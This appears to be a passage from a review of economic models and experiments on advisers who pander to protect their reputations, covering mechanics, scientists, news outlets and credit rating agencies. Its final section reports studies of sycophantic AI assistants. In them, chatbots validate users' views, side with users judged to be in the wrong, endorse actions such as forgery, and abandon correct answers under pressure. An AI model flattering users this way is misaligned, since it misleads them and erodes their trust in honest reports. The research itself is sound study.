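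With the squared losses and 75% accurate signals of the earlier examples, the lie would do three times as much harm as good, so she would tell the truth. Morris shows that for some other loss functions the lie would do more good than harm. This could happen if the audience changes its action a lot when it comes to believe in state 1, but only a little when it comes to believe in state 0. The good adviser then can't always be honest in equilibrium, even if she is extremely patient. Morris states the result more strongly in his main text, where he says that an informative equilibrium may not exist at all. The proof in his appendix rules out only complete honesty, so she might still tell the truth some of the time.

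A long relationship doesn't end babbling on minor questions either. Morris lets the questions vary in importance and focuses on equilibria in which a better reputation is always valuable. In all of them, the adviser babbles when a question is unimportant enough.

### The honest mechanic who loses his customers

Morris's audience always hears the next report, even if it ignores it. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows that much more can go wrong when the audience can stop consulting the adviser, who in this model is a car mechanic. Wolitzky (2024) goes through the argument in an MIT lecture, *Reputation in Markets*. Some invented numbers make it easier to follow.

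Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The customer's payoff is 1 from the right repair, −2 from the wrong one, and 0 from staying away. A good mechanic shares his customers' payoffs, including those of future customers. A bad one always replaces the engine. Each customer comes only once, and he can see which repairs the mechanic did on earlier cars but not whether the cars needed them.

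Suppose the mechanic has a 1% chance of being bad. An honest mechanic replaces half the engines he sees and a bad one replaces them all, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is bad. The probability that he is bad is 56% after seven replacements in a row and 72% after eight. Even a customer who expects good mechanics to be honest will hire him only if that probability is below two thirds, so eight replacements in a row would put him out of business.

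Suppose a good mechanic has had seven cars in a row that needed new engines, and the eighth needs one too. If he replaces the engine, he gets 1 now and never has another customer. If he does a useless tune-up, he gets −2 now but proves that he is good, so he can earn 1 from every later customer. He will choose the tune-up if he values each customer at more than three quarters as much as the one before.

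The eighth customer can work this out. Whatever the car needed, a good mechanic would do a tune-up and a bad one would replace the engine. Either repair is right only half the time and so is worth −0.5 on average, so the customer stays away. Seven replacements are therefore enough to ruin the mechanic, and he faces the same temptation with the seventh car. The seventh customer stays away too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, so even the first never hires the mechanic. If the initial suspicion were one in a million, it would take 21 replacements in a row to ruin the mechanic instead of eight, but the first customer would still stay away.

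This argument assumes that customers always hire a mechanic who has proved he is good. Without that assumption, some customers may hire him, but his average payoff still falls toward zero as he becomes more patient, even though patience should help a long relationship work.

The mechanic can't recover because customers who stay away learn nothing new about him. A customer who needs only one repair has no reason to risk a bad one so that later customers can find out what the mechanic is like. Ely and Välimäki also show that the parties can avoid the loss if they all have long-run objectives. A long relationship can therefore help, but only if it is long for both the adviser and the audience.

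### When reputation does harm

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is reputation bad?*, worked out which features of the mechanic's story matter. The audience must be free to stay away, and its absence must hide what the adviser would have done. It takes part only if it expects good conduct, but good conduct must sometimes produce evidence that bad conduct produces more often, as when an honest mechanic replaces an engine. The adviser must also have some way to make that evidence less likely, such as the useless tune-up, that would keep the audience away if it saw it coming. If the adviser is patient and advisers who are always honest are rare enough, he then does hardly better than if nobody ever consulted him. (The proof also requires either that the audience's absence is the worst thing that can happen to him or that his conduct can produce only two kinds of evidence.)

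These conditions can hold where nobody is giving advice. One of their examples is a teacher whose students choose courses based on past evaluations. Good teaching usually earns good evaluations, but a bad teacher who manipulates the evaluations always gets them. Good evaluations are therefore slightly suspicious, and a good teacher could look more honest by teaching worse. In the model, if she is patient, no students take her course.

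Feedback is a weaker remedy here than it was for Gentzkow and Shapiro's news outlet. If customers could see perfectly whether each repair had been right, a needed engine replacement would leave the mechanic's reputation unchanged, since both kinds of mechanic would have done it. But if their information is wrong one time in ten, a replacement that seems right raises the odds that he is bad by 11%, and one that seems wrong raises them tenfold. An honest mechanic's needed replacements will sometimes look unnecessary, so he still has a reason to avoid replacing engines. Ely and colleagues prove that the harmful effect persists at any level of accuracy short of perfect. The effect disappears if customers can observe the mechanic's whole way of working, including what he would have done with a different car.

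Always-honest mechanics, who would never do the wrong repair, can also keep customers hiring, but only if there are enough of them. With the payoffs above, customers will always hire if more than a third of mechanics are always honest. When always-honest and bad mechanics are both rare, the always-honest ones must far outnumber the bad ones, and the required ratio grows without limit as both become rarer. Wolitzky explains that a small chance that the mechanic is always honest doesn't change what an ordinary good mechanic will do when one more replacement would ruin him.

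A good mechanic could also solve the problem by paying his customers. If he can give each one enough money to make hiring him worthwhile whatever he does to the car, there is an equilibrium in which he pays at first and eventually shows that he isn't bad. The payments keep customers coming long enough to learn about him.

### Does the market collapse in the laboratory?

Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), in *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, tested whether reputation can hurt the person who has it, using an experiment in which it could either help or harm. A long-run player dealt with a series of short-run players, and the experiment varied whether the short-run players could observe the long-run player's past choices.

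Reputation seldom did harm, so the feared collapse was unusual. But reputation also helped less than the theory suggests. When concern for reputation conflicted with concern for other people, concern for other people far outweighed it.

Concern for others doesn't by itself contradict the theory. The good mechanic in the model also wants his customers to get the right repair, but he gives one of them the wrong repair for the sake of later customers. The players in the experiment may have been less willing to hurt the person they were dealing with for that reason. If working mechanics feel the same way, customers have no reason to stay away, and the unravelling never starts.

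The California market for vehicle inspections has not closed. Hubbard found that inspectors there tend to help cars pass. The good mechanic in the model errs in the same direction, but Hubbard's finding is weak evidence for the model, because drivers want their cars to pass and inspectors may simply be pleasing them.

### Facts that advisers can prove but keep to themselves

The mechanic's customers can't check his diagnosis. Hard evidence could keep Morris's adviser honest about what her signal was, but she could still deny having one. In Orzach's model of self-censorship, the audience can check the evidence it is shown but can't tell whether a silent adviser is hiding something or has found nothing.

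Orzach's first example is the economist Roland Fryer, who says Harvard colleagues warned him not to publish data showing no racial disparities in the police's use of high-level force because it would ruin his career. Even when readers can check a finding, they may ask Loury's question about what type of person would say such a thing.

In the model, a social scientist may have evidence about affirmative action that would help a university dean choose a policy. An unbiased scientist wants what the dean wants, a biased one wants a particular policy, and both want to look unbiased. The scientist can show or withhold her evidence, but she can't invent any. An unbiased scientist has evidence with probability q_u and a biased one with probability q_b. These probabilities may differ because people with an agenda look harder for facts that support it. Orzach quotes Loury's remark that people genuinely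 committed to justice did not get entangled in arcane arguments about the economics of boycotting South Africa.

Suppose that the dean is 80% sure the scientist is unbiased, and that q_u is 20% and q_b is 60%. If every scientist showed whatever she had, then

P(unbiased | shows evidence) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57

The adviser's reputation would fall from 80% to 57% even though nobody doubted the evidence. If she cares enough about her reputation, she will keep quiet.

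In Orzach's simplest case, the dean must choose between two policies and will choose the first unless he sees evidence for the second. The biased scientist always wants the second, and when the evidence supports it, the dean and the unbiased scientist would prefer it too. But if biased scientists are sufficiently more likely to have such evidence and both kinds of scientist value their reputations highly, neither kind shows it, and the dean always chooses the first policy.

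In a second case, the evidence can support any policy along a scale, and the biased scientist wants the highest possible one. Scientists who care enough about their reputations then hide every finding that would lead the dean to choose a higher policy than he would without evidence. Unbiased scientists can still show findings that would lead him to choose a lower one, so the evidence he sees is true but favors only lower policies.

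The effect reverses if the audience thinks unbiased scientists are more likely to have evidence. Silence then suggests bias, so even biased scientists reveal all their evidence if they care enough about their reputation. In the cheap-talk version, who is more likely to have evidence doesn't change the result, because anyone can claim to have it.

Orzach proposes that scientists commit to what they will publish before they see the data. About a third of economists who run randomised trials already file a plan stating which outcomes they will publish. When a scientist has promised to publish everything, an awkward result doesn't reveal whether he is biased. A scientist who refuses to make that promise looks biased. If reputation matters enough, there is an equilibrium in which biased and unbiased scientists both promise full disclosure, and the dean does as well as if he had seen the data himself.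 But when scientists care little about their reputations, commitment can hurt the dean, because it lets biased scientists choose more skilfully what to reveal.

A plan also needs somebody to enforce it. Orzach suggests that a journal or sponsor could refuse to publish results outside the plan and require all results within it to be published. Enforcement wouldn't help if merely choosing to study the question made a scientist look biased. The model leaves this problem out by fixing each kind of scientist's chance of finding evidence, though Orzach recognises that concern for reputation may discourage people from looking for it.

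### How a little suspicion can improve the evidence

Concern for reputation may also lead advisers to gather better evidence. Xu (2011), in *Reputational Concern with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, returns to cheap talk but lets the adviser pay for a more accurate signal before she reports. An unbiased adviser pays only if she cares moderately about her reputation. If she cares too little, the better signal isn't worth buying. If she cares too much, she will give the answer that makes her look unbiased whatever she finds, so a better signal is useless to her. In between, she reports honestly, and a more accurate signal makes it easier for her to stand out from a biased adviser.

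An audience may therefore do better when it has some reason to suspect the adviser. If it were certain that she was unbiased, she would report honestly but could not improve her reputation by doing extra work. Suppose that a signal requiring little work is right 60% of the time and one requiring more work is right 80% of the time. Without advice, the audience's average squared loss is 0.25. Honest advice based on the weaker signal reduces this by only 0.01. If there is a 10% chance that the adviser is biased, and this leads an unbiased adviser to get the better signal, the reduction is 0.074, even though a biased adviser would always report 1.

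Xu contrasts this result with those of Morris and of Ely and his co-authors, whose models imply that the possibility of a biased adviser only hurts the audience. In those models the adviser's information is fixed, so suspicion can only affect whether she passes it on. In Xu's model, the audience gains only if biased advisers are rare enough that the benefit of better evidence exceeds the harm they do.

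## Do real people and news outlets pander in this way?

People do misreport to be believed or to win approval, and there is some evidence that newspapers and credit rating agencies do too. Their motives are harder to establish, because different motives often lead to the same report. Laboratory experiments help because the experimenter knows what the adviser knew and decides what she can gain by misreporting. The Bocconi experiment with coloured balls used this approach to test whether advisers misreport to look competent. Political questions are more complicated, because the audience may want one of the answers to be true.

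### Paying people to be believed

Thaler (2023), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, recruited 750 American social media users, half Democrats and half Republicans, counting people who only leaned toward a party. Half were senders and half were receivers of messages about factual questions on which the parties tend to disagree. One question was whether the rate of violent felonies in Texas was higher or lower among undocumented immigrants than among US citizens, for whom it was given as 213 per 100,000. The receiver first stated his prior belief about the answer. The sender then learned the correct answer and chose a true or a false message, and the receiver estimated the probability that the message was true.

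Thaler paid some senders according to this estimate. The more the receiver trusted the message, the better the sender's chance of a large bonus. Other senders earned nothing from their messages, and nobody profited from leaving a receiver with the wrong answer. On some questions the sender knew the receiver's party. She also chose a separate message for each prior he might hold, so Thaler could compare what she would tell a Democrat and a Republican with the same prior.

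Paying senders to be believed made them less honest. Unpaid senders chose the false message 21% of the time on political questions. Pay raised the rate of false messages by 7.3 percentage points, or 34%, and by 10.7 points when the truth went against the receiver's party. Among unpaid senders, 43% never sent a false message, compared with 21% of paid ones. Thaler (2025) reaches the same conclusions in a later version of the paper.

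Paid senders also catered to receivers' priors. They were about 25 percentage points more likely to send the false message to a receiver who was certain it was true than to one who was certain it was false, compared with a difference of about 6 points for unpaid senders. This resembles the pandering in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, where outlets agree with the audience's prior to look accurate. But in that model, a source has no reason to treat a Democrat and a Republican with the same prior differently, as paid senders did. They were 7.1 points more likely to send a false message if it suited the receiver's party than if the true message did. The receiver's party had no measurable effect on unpaid senders, who slightly favored false messages that suited their own party.

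### Why an honest message might not seem honest

Thaler's explanation is that senders expect receivers to engage in motivated reasoning, giving more credit to news they would like to be true. In the model behind the experiment, the sender values telling the truth at τ and gains γ times the receiver's rating, which runs from 0 to 1. A receiver who reasons this way adds λ/2 to the rating of a welcome message, up to 1, and subtracts λ/2 from the rating of an unwelcome one.

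Suppose the receiver expects the sender to be honest. He will then give a welcome message a rating of 1 and an unwelcome one a rating of 1 − λ/2. A sender with an unwelcome truth gets γ(1 − λ/2) + τ if she reports it and γ if she sends the welcome falsehood. She will tell the truth only if

τ/γ ≥ λ/2

If the receiver reasons without bias, λ is zero. Honesty is then an equilibrium whatever his prior, because the sender knows the truth for certain, like the news outlet with a perfect signal.

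The model also explains how a receiver could fail to notice pandering. Suppose honesty is worth 20 rating points to the sender, and she thinks the receiver will mark an unwelcome truth down by 30, so she lies. If he thinks he would mark it down by only 10, and assumes she thinks so too, he will expect her to be honest and will believe the lie.

The receivers in the experiment did behave as if they had missed it. They knew whether their sender was earning money from their ratings, and they had all played the sender in a practice round. Yet on average they rated paid senders' messages 0.3 points higher than unpaid senders', a difference that could easily be chance. They did take some account of the sender, rating messages from members of their own party 6 points higher than messages from the other party.

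*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) describes research in which people are highly alert to informants' motives, and uses this to explain why many people trust teachers but few trust lobbyists. Thaler's receivers may have been less alert because a payment for being rated truthful sounds like a payment for telling the truth, whereas a lobbyist obviously gains from one conclusion.

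Senders seem to have overestimated how partisan receivers were. They predicted that receivers with a prior of 50% would rate a message that suited their party 30 points higher than one that didn't. The actual gap for receivers matched with paid senders was about 11 points, and some of that reflected the receivers' priors. Thaler suggests that correcting this misperception might reduce false messages.

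### Ruling out a suspicion of bias

An explanation closer to Morris's model could account for the same results without motivated reasoning. Suppose a Democrat suspects that some senders want to push Republican answers on him. A message that suits Democrats will then look more trustworthy to him, because those senders would be unlikely to send it. A sender who wants him to believe the message will therefore avoid the Republican answer, even if it is true.

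Thaler's second experiment removed any reason to suspect someone's motives, since nobody chose the messages to influence the receivers. Each receiver answered a question with a number that he thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. A computer then showed him two messages, one saying that the truth was higher than his answer and the other that it was lower. He had to judge which message was more likely to be true, or call it a tie, though by his own estimate they were equally likely.

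Thaler (2024) developed this test in *The Fake News Effect* and found politically motivated reasoning on subjects including immigration, crime and climate change. The 50 receivers in the new experiment showed it too. Those with a party preference thought the message that suited their party was more likely to be true 38% of the time, thought the other message was more likely to be true 29% of the time, and rated the two equally likely in the remaining cases.

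Five hundred senders saw the correct answers and in effect bet on which message a receiver would believe. Their choices couldn't change what the receiver saw or earned. Paid senders were 14.5 percentage points more likely to choose the false message when it suited the receiver's party than when the truth did. The receiver's party again made no significant difference to unpaid senders. Overall, paying senders raised the share of false choices on political questions by about 8 percentage points.

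This is good evidence that people will choose falsehoods because they expect others to engage in motivated reasoning. Suspicion of bias may still have played a part in the first experiment, where receivers were judging real people. But the effect of party was at least as large when there was nobody to suspect, so Morris's explanation isn't needed.

Senders were also willing to pay for information about their audience. In the last few rounds, they could accept a slightly lower payoff to be sure of learning the receiver's party before choosing a message. Between 56% and 63% did so on each political question, compared with less than half on each neutral one. Those who paid chose false messages 41% of the time, compared with 30% for those who didn't. Learning the receiver's party made paid senders less truthful. When Thaler decided at random who would learn it, paid senders who did chose false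 messages 6.5 percentage points more often than those who didn't. Because the choice was random, this difference can't be explained by less honest people wanting the information more.

The experiments provide less evidence about reputation in the sense that Morris or Gentzkow and Shapiro had in mind, because senders earned money when receivers believed a particular message and had no future advice whose credibility they needed to protect. Another version of the first experiment came closer to testing reputation by paying senders more if receivers judged them more truthful overall than a rival. This incentive had no significant effect on how truthful senders were, and the receiver's party mattered less. The estimates are too imprecise to show that an overall reputation makes no difference, but they suggest that paying for approval of each message does more harm. Thaler also points out that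 dealing with the same receiver repeatedly could increase or reduce pandering, because receivers might learn from a sender's past messages not to trust her.

### What students say when others may be listening

The experiment in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri 2024) comes closer to Morris's subject. It compared opinions that American students gave anonymously with opinions they thought other students might see.

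In an earlier draft, Braghieri (2021) describes the first round, at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Students rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with ten sensitive statements on subjects such as Confederate statues, preferred pronouns and reparations for slavery. Braghieri promised one group anonymity and told the other that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers and that the laboratory already had their names on file. Both claims were true, but Braghieri removed the names before sharing the answers. The warning was less subtle in a later round at the University of California, San Diego. In the registration for that experiment, *PC 3*, Braghieri (2023) planned to show students in the public group their own first and last names on the screen.

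At Santa Barbara, public answers were 0.24 standard deviations closer than private ones to the opinion that a separate group of students had identified as more acceptable on campus. That is about half a point on the scale, or a quarter of the gap between liberal students' private opinions and everyone else's. Moderates and conservatives shifted their answers more than liberals did, so the gap between the two groups was one and a half times as large in private as in public. The public answers therefore made the campus look more united than it was.

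Students differ in how much they care about what others think, so the audience can't tell whether a public 7 came from a student who meant 7 or from a nervous student who meant 5. If every student added one point to her answer, the audience could subtract it.

Braghieri measured the loss by examining how well the answers predicted other things about the students, including their political ideology, how much of a possible $100 prize they would give to a women's organisation, and whether they later signed an anonymous petition for compulsory training on sexual harassment. The public answers carried 25–50% less information about these than the private ones did. Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure* gives the loss as 30–50% for the published version, which covers both universities. The loss applies even to an audience that understands perfectly how students adjust what they say.

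Real audiences did worse. In the 2021 draft, other students predicted fairly well how far the average answer would shift, but most didn't realise that political ideology was the main source of the differences between students. They therefore took public agreement with some of the statements as a much stronger sign of a student's ideology than it was. Orlando describes a similar result in the published version, where students tended to accept their peers' public statements as sincere unless the researchers drew attention to social image. Like Thaler's receivers, they didn't allow enough for the speaker's wish to make a good impression.

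The experiment shows that concern about an audience changes what people say and makes it less informative, which is Morris's main prediction. It can't show that they worry about looking biased. In the model Braghieri uses, students gain esteem when others think they privately hold the approved opinion. Some may fear that classmates will take the other opinion as a sign of prejudice, while others may just want to fit in. A prejudiced student hiding her prejudice would shift her answer in the same direction as an unprejudiced student who doubted that a policy worked, so the results don't distinguish Morris's bad adviser from his good one.

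Both campuses are also well known for being liberal, so the answer that made a student look unprejudiced was usually the one most of her audience already agreed with. To tell whether students wanted to look unprejudiced or to agree with their audience, a study would need an audience like Morris's policy maker, who has no opinion about the policy but is suspicious of people who oppose it. The students had no expert evidence to pass on, and nobody was going to act on their answers, so we don't know whether they would have hidden something their audience needed to know.

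### Do newspapers follow their readers or their owners?

For newspapers, the main field evidence comes from Gentzkow and Shapiro's *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010). They identified phrases that one party in Congress used more than the other, such as the Republicans' "death tax" for the estate tax, and measured which party's language each of more than 400 American daily newspapers resembled. Newspapers that used more Republican language sold relatively better in more Republican neighbourhoods, and newspapers in more Republican areas used more Republican language. Readers' politics accounted for about a fifth of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity accounted for far less.

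This is evidence against the idea that newspapers mainly exist to promote their owners' politics. It doesn't show whether readers prefer like-minded newspapers because they think those papers are more accurate, as in Gentzkow and Shapiro's own theory, or because they enjoy them more, as Mullainathan and Shleifer assumed.

Owners may matter more in television. In *Local News and National Politics* (2019), Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain studied local stations after the broadcasting company Sinclair bought them. The stations moved to the right and covered more national politics, and their audiences shrank slightly compared with those of other stations in the same places. A company trying only to please its viewers or win their trust would not have wanted that result. Slant alone is therefore poor evidence of pandering, even when an outlet's views match those of much of its audience.

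In *The Demand for News* (2024), Felix Chopra, Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth tested more directly what readers want. They varied whether American participants believed that an outlet's reporting was left-biased, right-biased or unbiased, then measured interest in a newsletter of its articles. Participants were less interested if they thought the outlet was biased against their side, but not if they thought it was biased in their favour. If they had wanted only accurate news, either bias should generally have reduced their interest.

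The result favours Mullainathan and Shleifer's explanation, since participants who knew about a bias were not mistaking it for accuracy. It isn't decisive, because a reader may sensibly want an outlet that weighs evidence as she would. It also covers only what readers choose and doesn't explain why editors write as they do. But if newspapers cater to their readers, and many readers will accept a bias that suits them, newspapers could be slanted even if no editor worries about a reputation for accuracy.

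Motivated reasoning makes the two explanations harder to separate. A reader may want the truth but find stories more believable when she hopes they are true, so an outlet that pleases her will also seem more accurate. Thaler suggests this might explain some of the earlier findings on media slant. An outlet would then have a reason to slant its reports even for readers with no firm prior, as long as it knew what they hoped to hear.

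### Credit ratings after the financial crisis

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's tell investors how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Borrowers usually pay for the ratings, so investors have reason to suspect the agencies rate them too generously. That suspicion grew after highly rated mortgage investments failed in 2007 and 2008. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 made it easier for investors to sue the agencies and for regulators to punish them. In practice, an agency risked punishment only for ratings that were too high, since nobody was likely to sue over a low rating for a company that stayed solvent.

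Supporters hoped that the Act would make ratings more accurate, but under Morris's model it could make them less accurate. If high ratings make an agency look biased, even an honest one may give ratings that are too low, and investors will then learn less from a low rating.

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found the pattern that Morris's model predicts. The study examined 26,625 ratings of American corporate bonds from 2006 to 2012. After the Act, the odds that a bond was rated "junk" (below investment grade) were 1.19 times as high as before for companies in similar financial condition. The odds of a false warning, defined as a junk rating for a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high.

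Investors also reacted less to downgrades after the Act. The average fall in a bond's price around a downgrade shrank from 1.02% to 0.65%. The average fall in the company's share price shrank from 2.5% to 1.2%, although the evidence for that change is weaker. Bond prices responded to upgrades much as they had before. This is consistent with investors having realised that agencies now give some low ratings to protect themselves.

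Without any adjustments, false warnings fell from 45% of ratings to 39%, and the average rating improved, because companies were recovering from the recession. Dimitrov and colleagues find an increase in false warnings only after allowing for companies' finances and market conditions, so the result depends on how well they made those adjustments. Their measure also counts almost every junk rating as a false warning, because even junk bonds rarely default within a year. They got similar results when they allowed two years for a default and when they counted only lower grades of junk.

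Investors' reactions are more convincing evidence because they don't depend on how one defines an error. But agencies changed ratings in smaller steps after the Act, which could also explain these reactions, since investors might reasonably react less to a smaller downgrade.

Even if the agencies did become too cautious, they may have feared lawsuits rather than looking biased. Dimitrov and colleagues cite a model by Goel and Thakor in which one-sided legal liability is enough to push ratings down. To connect their results to reputation, they compared industries in which a third agency, Fitch, had very different market shares. Where Fitch's share was small, Moody's and Standard & Poor's earned more from their dominant position and so had more to lose from a damaged reputation. In the quarter of cases where Fitch's share was lowest, the odds of a junk rating more than doubled after the Act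 and the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold. Elsewhere, ratings did not change significantly, and the odds of a false warning rose by only about a third.

Fear of lawsuits alone would not obviously produce such a large difference, so the comparison supports a reputational motive. It doesn't rule out the legal one, because an agency could also lose more future business after a lawsuit or a regulator's penalty where it faced less competition. It also doesn't show which reputation was at stake. An agency whose highly rated borrower defaults may look biased or incompetent, and could lower its ratings to avoid either impression. Fitch's role was also changing. *The Game Changer* (2021) found that after the Act, companies near the boundary between investment grade and junk were less likely to seek a third rating, which typically came from Fitch.

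Whatever the agencies' motive, their caution may have harmed the companies they rated. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment after the Act, compared with similar companies that had no rating and so could not be downgraded.

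## Do users take agreement as a sign that an AI assistant is unbiased?

Users often take agreement as a sign that an assistant is unbiased. In the most direct test, people who discussed politics with chatbots tended to see one that agreed with them as unbiased and one that argued with them as highly biased. It is less clear that this misleads them. In another large experiment, people with opposite inclinations made more similar decisions after consulting an agreeable chatbot than on their own.

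Sycophancy is an AI assistant's tendency to shift its answers toward what the user believes or wants to hear. The assistant may accept a user's factual mistake, take her side in a quarrel, support her politics or fail to question how she describes a situation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that researchers have measured all of these as sycophancy. But an assistant that does more of one doesn't always do more of the others. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave a model either mildly or strongly sycophantic instructions. Both versions validated users about 94% of the time, but the strongly sycophantic one accepted the user's framing of a situation 72% of the time, compared with 59% for the milder one.

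A user can't easily spot sycophancy, because she sees only the answers to her own questions. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, observe that a chatbot will probably agree both with someone who thinks films are getting longer and with someone who thinks they are getting shorter. Naveed and Fain tested a model with no special instructions on 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair describing one conflict from opposite sides. In a quarter of the pairs, it told both people that they were not in the wrong. Nobody else reads a user's private conversation, whereas a slanted newspaper prints the same story for everyone, so people who disagree with it can point out the slant.

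### Chatbots that agree and chatbots that argue

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, roughly balanced between Democrats and Republicans. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the design. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot, another with a version instructed to validate their views, and a third with a version instructed to question them. A fourth group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, a newer model, and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

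Rathje and colleagues deliberately slanted two chatbots, one toward each participant's opinion and the other away from it. Participants consistently preferred the agreeable chatbot. They correctly saw the disagreeable one as highly biased but mistakenly saw the agreeable one as unbiased. Readers in Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang's model make a similar mistake about sources that share their slant.

The agreeable chatbot also made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable one made them less so. The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three different models, examined why by comparing chatbots that presented facts with chatbots that only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for the change in attitudes, and validation accounted for people's enjoyment. A company that removed the validation might therefore make its assistant less pleasant to use without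 making it less misleading.

The results don't show how users would judge an assistant that followed the evidence and happened to disagree with them, because the disagreeable chatbot would have argued against participants whatever the evidence was. Some participants may also have used "biased" to mean only "against my side".

### What a reputation for bias costs

An assistant that looks biased has less influence, even when what it says is true. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT try to correct an economic misconception held by each of 2,144 Americans, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that "Buy American" policies make the country richer. They instructed ChatGPT to stay truthful and argue for the view that most academic economists hold.

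Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read that chatbots can have biases, in no particular direction, which AI companies try to correct. The other half read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward sources favouring the party they opposed. Half of this group also read about the possible political ties of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw him shown with a politician from that party.

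Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale among participants who saw the blank screen. It fell by 0.86 points among those who saw the stronger warning, or 28% less (95% confidence interval 16–40%). The milder warning reduced persuasion by 23%. Without a warning, 34% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22% of those who saw the stronger one. Both warnings also reduced persuasion compared with the message about bias in no particular direction, so people were reacting to the idea that ChatGPT was biased against their side.

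The participants who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more than the others, so they were still paying attention. They were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

ChatGPT had the same instructions and argued the same case in every group, but its influence fell by more than a quarter when people suspected it of bias. This is the loss that Morris's adviser fears. However, DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't warn anyone that ChatGPT was biased in favour of their own party, so their experiment doesn't show whether people discount a bias that suits them. The newspaper readers studied by Chopra, Haaland and Roth lost interest in an outlet only when its bias went against them.

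### Trusting an assistant that takes your side

Outside politics, an assistant can please users by telling them they behaved well. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of a set of problematic actions that included forging a former supervisor's signature.

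Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined that they were the person in the wrong in a dispute from the forum, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. These were the results of the live conversations, on seven-point scales:

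| | Effect of an affirming chatbot, compared with a critical one | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | +0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

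Trust in an assistant's ability is close to a reputation for competence, and trust in its integrity is closer to a reputation for being unbiased. Affirming users increased both kinds of trust by about the same amount, so an assistant would have a similar incentive to take the user's side whichever reputation its developer cared about.

Participants often described the affirming chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the more objective people thought their adviser was, the more its affirmation convinced them that they were in the right. That experiment also varied whether participants believed the adviser was a human or an AI. They trusted the adviser less when they believed it was an AI, but its affirmation influenced them just as much.

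Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. The experiments compared only approval with disapproval, so the higher trust in affirming chatbots might partly reflect annoyance at being criticised. It may also be reasonable to trust an adviser less when it condemns you after hearing a short account of a long quarrel.

### When agreement starts to look like flattery

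Agreement stops making a source look unbiased once the audience suspects flattery, and compliments may arouse that suspicion. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot. Some versions moved toward the participant's opinion, while others kept a balanced view. Within each group, some versions complimented the participant and others used a neutral tone.

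When the chatbot moved toward the participant's opinion in a neutral tone, it seemed more authentic and participants trusted it more. When it also paid compliments, shifting its opinion made it seem less authentic and reduced trust. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal but start to look for a motive when there are two. Agreement may therefore be more dangerous when it comes without compliments.

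The experiment had only about 56 people for each version, so its estimates of these effects are imprecise. But Cheng and colleagues found something similar in one of their experiments. Affirmation raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply was warm and human-like than when it was neutral and machine-like, though this difference was only just statistically significant.

Naveed and Fain studied how ordinary users rate assistants that differ in sycophancy. They used four versions of the same model. They gave one no special instructions, told one to be mildly sycophantic and another to be strongly sycophantic, and told the fourth, which they called "objective", to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. They first tested all four with a simulated user who kept arguing for wrong answers. The objective version finished with 82% of its answers correct, the ordinary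 one with 60%, the mildly sycophantic one with 45% and the strongly sycophantic one with 9%. Without this pressure, all four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge.

Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the versions. They gave the objective version an average of 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. They also found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly better than the ordinary one, which was already quite sycophantic. On three sets of test questions, the ordinary version agreed with the user's stated view 72–80% of the time, whereas a neutral model would have done so about half the time.

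The participants were discussing matters of opinion and hadn't seen the test, so they weren't knowingly choosing inaccuracy. The instructions changed both the assistant's tone and how often it agreed, so Naveed and Fain can't tell which change people disliked. In a separate task, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions. The final emails were about equally good, so their quality would have given people no reason to prefer the objective version.

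### Sycophantic advice that brought people closer together

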